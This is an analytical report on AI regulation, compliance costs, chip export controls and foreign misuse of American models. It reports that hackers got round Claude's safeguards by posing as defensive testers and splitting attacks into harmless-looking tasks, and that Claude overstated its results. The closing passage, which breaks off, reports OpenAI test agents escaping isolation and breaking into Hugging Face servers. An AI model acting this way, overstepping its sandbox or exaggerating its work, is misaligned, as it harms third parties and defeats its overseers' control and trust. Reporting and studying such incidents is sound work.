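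Aghion and colleagues also found that the French rules reduced only incremental inventions. A company that expects to cross the threshold wants an invention valuable enough to justify the extra duties, so it still attempts radical ones. This offers limited reassurance about AI, where much of the progress consists of small improvements. The finding also conflicts with an earlier study of multinational companies by Griffith and Macartney, which found that employment protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect incremental innovation.

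The French results show only the cost of the rules. Aghion and colleagues warn that the rules could still be worthwhile if people value job security highly enough.

### Apps after the European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the European Union on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR made about a third of the available apps disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by 47%. They estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

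Most of that loss comes from apps that were never created, because the apps that disappeared had few users. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so GDPR seems to have prevented successes as well as failures. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, the cost of the rule would have deterred them only from creating apps that were going to fail.

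Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and in 2018 it removed old apps on a large scale for the first time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop.

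This objection is convincing for the apps that disappeared, but less so for the drop in new ones. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. The decline began on both stores before GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the market may have been slowing anyway. It is hard to tell which, because GDPR covers any company in the world that handles Europeans' data, leaving hardly any unaffected apps for comparison.

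Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. GDPR therefore had some effect, even if the estimate of a third is too high.

The study is most relevant to rules for start-ups that build products with AI, and applies less directly to frontier models, which only a handful of companies make. But success can be hard to predict there too, as DeepSeek showed when it released R1. A licensing law that applied to small developers might keep out a company that would have made an important advance. SB 53 avoids most of this danger because it applies only once a developer is large.

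### Venture investment after the same law

Investors also became more cautious about European technology companies. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used difference-in-differences. For example, suppose monthly deals fall from 100 to 90 in Europe and rise from 100 to 110 in the United States. If Europe would otherwise have followed the American trend, the law reduced European deals by 20 a month, although the observed fall is only ten.

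Jia and colleagues found 17.6% fewer weekly deals in Europe than the American trend would predict, using data from only the first four months after GDPR took effect. They later extended the data to April 2019. In the published version, summarised in INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the reduction in monthly deals was 26.1% overall, 34% for early-stage deals and about 30% for companies up to three years old. Some of the effect shrank after six months.

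Comparing Europe with the United States could exaggerate the worldwide loss. An investor who backs a company in Boston instead of Berlin lowers the European total and raises the American one, so the same decision counts twice in the gap between them. But someone worried about national competitiveness cares about this shift. Jia and colleagues also found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, so the American trend alone does not explain the results.

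Europe may have lost expertise as well as money. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that American investors became less likely to invest alone in a European company or to lead a group investing in one.

Supporters of deregulation can reasonably use these results to argue that strict rules would drive investors away from American AI start-ups. However, uncertainty may have been part of the problem, since national authorities enforce GDPR and investors could not be sure what each would accept. A clear federal AI law might therefore attract more investment than the present mixture of state laws and private negotiations with the White House.

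The results are much weaker evidence about frontier developers, which can afford large legal departments. Jia and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Krasteva and others in which higher compliance costs for small companies shift innovation towards established ones. That would reduce competition but not necessarily slow the development of the best American models. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer competitors would make a disaster less likely.

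### The $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes $39 billion of this to cheaper contracts and $561 billion to higher tax receipts.

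Wagener derives the $39 billion from the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government will spend on consultants, lawyers and other professional contractors over ten years. He assumes that AI makes its users 15% more productive and that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20%, then multiplies the two to get a 3% saving. This works only if another 20% of all workers start using AI. If half of workers already use it and the number of users grows by 20%, the saving is 1.5%, or about $20 billion. Wagener also assumes that contractors would pass the entire saving on to the government, and he does not measure how much state laws reduce adoption.

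The larger figure is more seriously flawed because it credits preemption with all the growth that AI is predicted to bring. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted that AI would make the American economy 1.5% bigger by 2035. Wagener counts 17.3% of that gain as tax revenue from preemption, which implies that without preemption, AI would add nothing to the economy for a decade. But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, at a time when states had already passed dozens of AI laws. Preemption would raise $56 billion in taxes if those laws prevented a tenth of the gain, and less than $6 billion if they prevented a hundredth.

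Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the total saving at up to $269 billion. In the November version, the contract savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, while the tax receipts rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. He had changed his assumptions about AI's economic effects. Neither version contains evidence about the effects of any particular state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the $600 billion figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

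CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using data that the National Conference of State Legislatures updated on 10 July. The number of bills introduced is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because fewer than one in eight had become law. The number enacted leaves out SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which governors signed later that year. The conference's list is also broad enough to include Montana's "right to compute" act, which limits the government's power to restrict computing.

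Other industry estimates have similar problems. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's original AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can check whether the projection was right.

CCIA has a better argument about small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from CCIA's president, Matt Schruers. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal information they may collect or keep for that purpose. A large company can design a system that satisfies both demands, but a small one might leave the state. Alan Butler of EPIC replied that a strong federal law would set a common standard, and that courts could resolve direct conflicts between it and state laws. This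 would help only where Congress had set a standard.

### What compliance costs a frontier developer

For the largest developers, the direct cost of following AI rules is small compared with the cost of building a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with an early, strict version of the EU's AI Act, which would have required risk evaluations, outside testing, technical documents and a quality management system. The table shows its results for one model, with the compliance costs summed from its separate figures.

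| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| About 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, argued for stricter rules and called its figures preliminary. It counted the full price of a developer's chips as an investment in one model, although developers use the same chips for many. If OpenAI used GPT-4's hardware for ten similar models, compliance costs would rise from 0.22% to about 1.2% of the investment in each. That is still small, and the generous San Francisco salaries used in the estimate push it up.

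The more important omission is time. The Future Society assumed that five extra employees would evaluate each model for three months at the low end of the range and for more than five months at the high end. Much of this work could overlap with development, as the tests in a 30-day review could. If none of it did, a rule that costs €1.4 million could delay a release by five months. A company's compliance budget is therefore almost useless for estimating how much of the American lead a rule would use up.

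In 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule, never put into effect, that would have made frontier developers report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). CCIA and other industry groups said this was far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but even the highest would occupy one employee for only about seven months.

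Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs. Both mainly require safety plans and reports, so the cost is probably closer to that of the Commerce Department's rule than to that of a licensing system. The fines are also modest. The highest is $3 million, for repeat violations in New York, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). That is 0.6% of the revenue at which California's additional duties begin. But New York's regulators can write further rules under the RAISE Act, so its cost could grow.

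Rules for ordinary businesses can cost far more in total because they cover so many companies. Economists working for California estimated that a set of new privacy rules, including some on automated decisions, would cover up to 52,326 businesses and cost about $3.4 billion in the first year. Rinehart's ten-year totals for these rules, $18 billion to $28 billion, seem much too high. The official figures for the part on automated decisions are $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each later year, which adds up to about $3.1 billion over ten years.

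Official estimates are not very reliable either. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates. One agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

### Whether rules can speed up innovation

In 1991 the Harvard economist Michael Porter suggested that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. Pollution is often a sign of waste, so a company that has to reduce it may discover cheaper ways to make its products. This became known as the Porter hypothesis.

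The evidence on how regulation affects innovation is mixed. In 1997 the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer compared American manufacturing industries over time. They found that industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but found little evidence that those industries obtained more patents. The extra research may have gone into meeting the rules rather than into better products.

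The hypothesis applies to AI only if developers are overlooking improvements that would pay for themselves. That is plausible for security, since a company in a hurry may neglect to protect a model until someone steals it. It is less plausible for model quality, because customers can quickly switch to a competitor. Some safety work, such as training with human feedback, has made AI more useful, but OpenAI developed that method without a law requiring it.

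A related argument is that people adopt a technology faster if they trust it, and that rules can create trust. Jia and colleagues describe evidence on both sides. In an experiment by Catherine Tucker, users of a website clicked on personalised advertisements more often after the site gave them more control over their personal information. The site had not changed how advertisers used the data, so the users responded to the feeling of control. But Tucker and Amalia Miller found that American hospitals adopted electronic medical records more slowly in states with strict medical privacy laws. Patients may have trusted those hospitals more, but the laws made the records less useful by limiting how hospitals could share them.

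Studies of liability also have mixed results. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that companies facing higher product liability costs generally did more research, except when the costs were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that inventors produced fewer new medical implants after lawsuits over failed implants frightened materials suppliers in the early 1990s. An AI law that clearly assigned responsibility could encourage hospitals and banks to buy AI tools, but one that exposed every supplier to unlimited claims could have the opposite effect.

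European officials make a similar claim about the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports their view that companies following the code will have simpler compliance, more legal certainty and possibly lower costs. Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral agreed to follow it. Meta refused and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Some companies apparently found the code tolerable, but their agreement isn't evidence that it sped up their work, since they had to obey the underlying law either way.

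### Delays and bans in Europe

There is some direct evidence about AI products, mostly from European privacy rules. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024 after the Irish privacy regulator objected to Meta's plan to train models on Europeans' posts. It launched a limited version there in March 2025. OpenAI released its video generator Sora to Americans in December 2024 and to Europeans about 12 weeks later. OpenAI didn't blame a particular law, and it also delayed the release in Britain, where the EU's AI Act doesn't apply.

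These delays made European customers wait months but seem to have had little effect on how quickly Meta and OpenAI developed new models. The companies could keep working and selling elsewhere. If the United States imposed a similar delay, its own developers would lose sales in their largest market but would not lose research time.

Italy provided a more abrupt test when its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first studied about 8,000 programmers and found that Italians' output fell by half for two working days, then recovered. They later studied over 36,000 and found that the ban temporarily increased the output of less experienced Italians but slowed experienced ones at routine tasks. Even for an outright ban, economists had trouble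 establishing whether people became more or less productive.

### Comparing China, Europe and Britain

China regulates generative AI closely, which makes it a difficult case for the argument that regulation causes a country to fall behind. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Official guidance from 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 and has had special rules for human-like services, such as companion chatbots, since July 2026. SB 53 has no comparable requirement for approval before release.

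Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the American frontier, though they might have caught up without the rules. Much of the testing concerns political content, which may take little time away from making a model more capable. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so developers can train new models and use them in their own research without waiting for approval. China's rules are therefore better evidence about whether regulation delays products than about whether it slows development.

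People who argue that regulation slows innovation usually cite the EU, which has strict digital rules and few leading AI companies. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 digital regulators.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the connection between regulation and weak innovation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She points out that Europe had fallen behind American technology companies before it passed most of its digital rules. She attributes the gap to divided markets, scarce investment capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract skilled immigrants. Her argument shows that regulation is not the only cause and may not be the main one, but the studies of GDPR suggest that regulation did some harm. If divided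 markets held Europe back, that also supports the case for replacing fifty state AI laws with one federal law.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, arguing that they would hurt competitiveness. Most of these duties will now begin in December 2027 rather than August 2026. The delay shows that European leaders have become more worried about the cost, but it does not measure the cost, because the duties had not yet applied. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier development, have applied to new models since August 2025. The EU could begin enforcing them only a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time to see their effect.

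Britain left the EU before the EU passed the AI Act, and it has no law for frontier models, although its government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful ones. Light regulation has not given Britain an independent rival to OpenAI, and Google owns its best-known developer, DeepMind. France has Mistral despite being subject to the AI Act. Britain and France also differ in their investors, universities and government support, so the comparison doesn't show that the EU's rules are harmless.

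The differences between the United States and its competitors are even larger. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investors put about $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. China cannot freely buy the best chips, and American companies can sell to a large, rich market that shares one language. Any of these could explain why the United States leads. With four places to compare and at least four possible causes, nobody can work out how much of the lead comes from having fewer rules.

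Comparing American states wouldn't solve this, because SB 53 covers the leading developers' models wherever they are sold. That leaves no similar group of companies outside the law, much as there were few apps outside GDPR. The federal testing system created in June 2026 could provide better evidence. Officials know when a developer submits a model and when they finish testing it, and the developer knows when it would otherwise have released it. If they published those dates, people could see how many days testing delayed each release instead of estimating the effect from studies of French factories and mobile apps.

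## Recorded foreign misuse, copying and chip diversion

Officials who cite the foreign threat can point to actual cases of spying, copying and smuggling, but some are much better established than others. Courts have decided a few, many rest on a company's account of its own records, and some of the most serious rest on statements by anonymous officials quoted in newspapers.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

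In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It said with "high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They broke into a handful of the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each attack. It also said that Claude often exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

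Many security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's report. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that defenders normally use to confirm such a report and look for the same intruders, or explain how it had calculated Claude's share of the work. The hackers relied mostly on well-known, freely available tools, so some researchers saw little more than ordinary automation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence.

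The misuse is the best-supported part of the account, because Anthropic could read what the hackers asked Claude to do. The link to the Chinese state is less certain, since outsiders have not seen the evidence for it, and the estimate of how independently Claude acted is even less certain.

Even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, the case does little to support the argument for speed. The hackers chose an American model, so faster American progress might have given them a better tool. Anthropic cut off their access because it monitored its customers, which it could do only because Claude ran on computers it controlled. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody could have cut them off.

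### Later misuse by state-linked users

Google reported in February 2026 that government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using its Gemini models to research targets, write deceptive emails and get help with code. Google had not seen any of them gain a capability that fundamentally changed the threat. The report came two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it is little evidence of what such groups could do with the models of late 2026.

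The same month, OpenAI described an account that it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's evidence came largely from the user's words, though its investigators matched some of them to real activity online.

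These reports depend on companies choosing to look for misuse and publish what they find. They cannot show how often misuse happens, and they leave out anyone who uses a Chinese open-weight model privately.

### Distillation of American models

In February 2026 Anthropic also accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee. In September the FBI and two other agencies officially backed such accusations, but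 no court seems to have ruled on them.

The three companies gave reporters no immediate response to Anthropic's accusations. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 with the reviewers' questions. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model included text written by OpenAI's models.

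Distillation is common, as China's Commerce Ministry said in its reply to the American agencies, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic complained that its rivals had used false accounts to break its terms of service, which is not obviously the same as theft. American developers are also in an awkward position to defend ownership of training data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

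It is even less clear how much the copying helped. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference to its next model. MiniMax's 13 million could have mattered more, but a company still needs chips and skilled engineers to turn another model's answers into a good model of its own.

Developers can defend against distillation by checking who their customers are. If only one developer checks carefully, a distiller can go to its competitors, which is an argument for a common rule. But such a rule would burden honest users, and determined companies might still buy access through intermediaries.

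### Selling H200 chips to China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The same day, the Justice Department revealed that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The case is among the best-proved examples of chip diversion.

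The administration's defence, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports, was that the chips were generations behind the latest technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. It replaced a presumption that the government would refuse a licence with case-by-case review, under several conditions:

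- Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.
- The seller had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

In November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, about a quarter of the number requested. According to *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), a Russian report on the records, officials had approved 21 of 54 applications, rejected one and returned nine without action, and were still reviewing the rest. Tencent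 and ByteDance could each buy 150,000 chips. The Pentagon lists Tencent and three other approved buyers as companies with military links, but the listing alone does not prohibit exports to them.

None of the chips approved under these licences had shipped by 11 May. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, when Beijing loosened its own block on imports, and that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. The licences covered more than 400 times the roughly 2,000 chips that DeepSeek used to train the model behind R1, so full delivery would have mattered a great deal.

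### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that was a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. According to a New York Times account summarised by Lau and colleagues, they stopped after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Nvidia's general counsel had already stopped sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections of some shipments were blocked. But in November 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

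On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned as Nvidia's CEO four days later. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to reinstate him, but did so on 23 November after Trump and Vance pressed its members. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The same day the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The department can list a company on reasonable suspicion, so the listing is not a finding of guilt.

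Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass through several companies, and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible and was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel had given conflicting testimony the day before.

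The smuggling of Nvidia chips is beyond reasonable dispute, since Jensen Huang acknowledges that it has happened and others have pleaded guilty. The allegations against Megaspeed and the claim that Alice Huang was a spy remain unproved. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on the spying claim as of November. Jensen Huang says that he did not believe she was a spy and gave her no confidential information.

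Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. That means less while the Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed's purchases. Whatever the inquiry finds, a president who asks a company's board to rehire its chief executive makes it harder for his officials to enforce the law against that company.

### Renting restricted chips abroad

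A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them in another country, so it may not need to smuggle them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Renting appeared to be legal. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden rule that would have limited renting, and did not replace it for 18 months.

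The Commerce Department filed a new interim rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, or a little over a third of the computing power DeepSeek used to train the model behind R1.

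The rule depends heavily on customer checks. An exporter must find out whether the data centre knows who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, the government presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Most exports of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for certain American-owned companies.

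The rule may be open to challenge in court. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law to cover it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the department thought it needed new authority. The department also now claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, and advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Companies can fairly object when the government reinterprets an old rule after they have built data centres around it.

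In its announcement, the department was unusually frank about divisions within the administration. It said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the department to issue it.

### The defence bill

Congress is considering tougher curbs on chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill. He was the last leader whose approval the measures needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The bill had not passed by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

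- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent their diversion to countries such as China.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after a period of negotiation with allies.

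Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should pass the defence bill without measures that would harm the chip industry. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, which would have given American customers the first chance to buy AI chips.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had also said that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some of its foreign cloud customers to use tracking software. Smugglers may find ways around the software, but the announcement is a reason for caution when companies say a proposed rule is impossible.

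### Whether sales keep China dependent

The best case for selling chips to China is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch. Each sale Nvidia makes also takes one from Huawei, which leaves Huawei with less money and experience to improve its chips and gives Nvidia more revenue to improve its own. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that American officials hoped for this when they let Nvidia resume sales of the weaker H20 in July 2025.

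Beijing blocked H200 imports for months even though China's developers were short of chips, which suggests that it takes the danger of dependence seriously. Selling American chips to China to keep it dependent may therefore not work, because a government determined to become self-sufficient can buy them to fill the gap while it keeps supporting Huawei. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese chips had already taken over the domestic market by the time the first H200s arrived.

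The United States also has to be willing to use its leverage. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that July, and Chinese buyers learned that American supplies were unreliable. In July 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in negotiations with China (quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld).

Chips help a Chinese developer immediately, whereas any benefit from Chinese dependence on them builds up over years. If the next two years of frontier development are decisive, as many supporters of speed believe, selling the chips makes little sense. It makes more sense if, as Jeffrey Ding expects, the competition depends on decades of gradual adoption. Unlike most opponents of regulation, Huang holds a view of AI that fits his position on exports.

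### Securing model weights

Chip controls and customer checks would do little if a foreign government could copy a finished American model. A model's weights, or trained parameters, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file gets the model without paying for the research.

No foreign government seems to have been publicly shown to have stolen a leading American model's weights. The best-proved AI theft involved trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing those secrets while he was working with Chinese companies. He had copied the documents to a personal account over about a year, which shows how long an insider can go unnoticed even at a rich and technically skilled company.

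*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. It proposes five levels of security, each of which should stop attacks of a given strength in most cases.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One capable person working for several days | Up to $1,000 |
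| 2 | One capable person working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals working for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 professionals working for a year with a state's support | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 leading experts working for years with a top cyber power's support | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer employees access to them, guarding against insiders and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. They think the highest level of security would take years of work and help from national security agencies. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

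Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their models. But a theft would also reduce the country's lead and could give criminals a dangerous tool, and the developer wouldn't bear those harms. Strict security also slows research by making it harder for employees to access the models they work on. A company in a close race may therefore choose less protection than the country needs.

A simple calculation shows when a security rule would preserve more of the lead than it costs. Suppose a theft would wipe out a lead of L months, and the rule lowers the probability of theft by q but delays the developer by d months. The rule is worthwhile if

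q × L > d.

With a seven-month lead, a rule that delays the developer by one month has to lower the probability of theft by more than 14 percentage points to justify the delay. For a one-week delay, about three points is enough. The reduction must be larger if the thief lacks the chips to use the model fully or if the developer soon replaces the model. It can be smaller if hostile use of the stolen model would do serious harm besides shortening the lead.

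Existing law requires much less than RAND recommends. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a minimum level of security. The November export rule removed a Biden-era control that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The government had never enforced that control, which would not have prevented theft anyway, but removing it leaves chips under much tighter federal control than the models trained on them.

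### What the cases imply for regulation

The foreign threat is real, and nearly all the remedies in these cases are rules on American companies. Nvidia has to apply for licences, exporters have to ask who uses their chips, and developers may have to guard their weights better. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, told AP that Huang's actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws.

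That goes too far if she means AI regulation in general. Someone can support strict chip controls and still oppose a law on discrimination in hiring or a 90-day wait before a developer uses a new model in its research. The Megaspeed case doesn't show whether safety tests prevent accidents. These cases do refute the general claim that any burden on an American AI company helps China, since some of the burdens exist to keep American technology from reaching China.

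Rules aimed at China can also backfire. A Malaysian data centre that cannot get Nvidia chips quickly might buy Huawei's, and the checks will delay honest exporters and raise their costs. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing could again restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need.

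## Incidents at American AI developers and what rules could have changed

In the most alarming AI incidents of 2026, models that American companies were testing broke into other computer systems without being asked to. Foreign hackers were not involved. Opponents of deregulation cite these incidents as evidence that weak rules are dangerous. One way to test this is to ask whether a particular rule would have prevented each break-in, cut it short or only revealed it sooner.

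### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the AI agents off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of its software.

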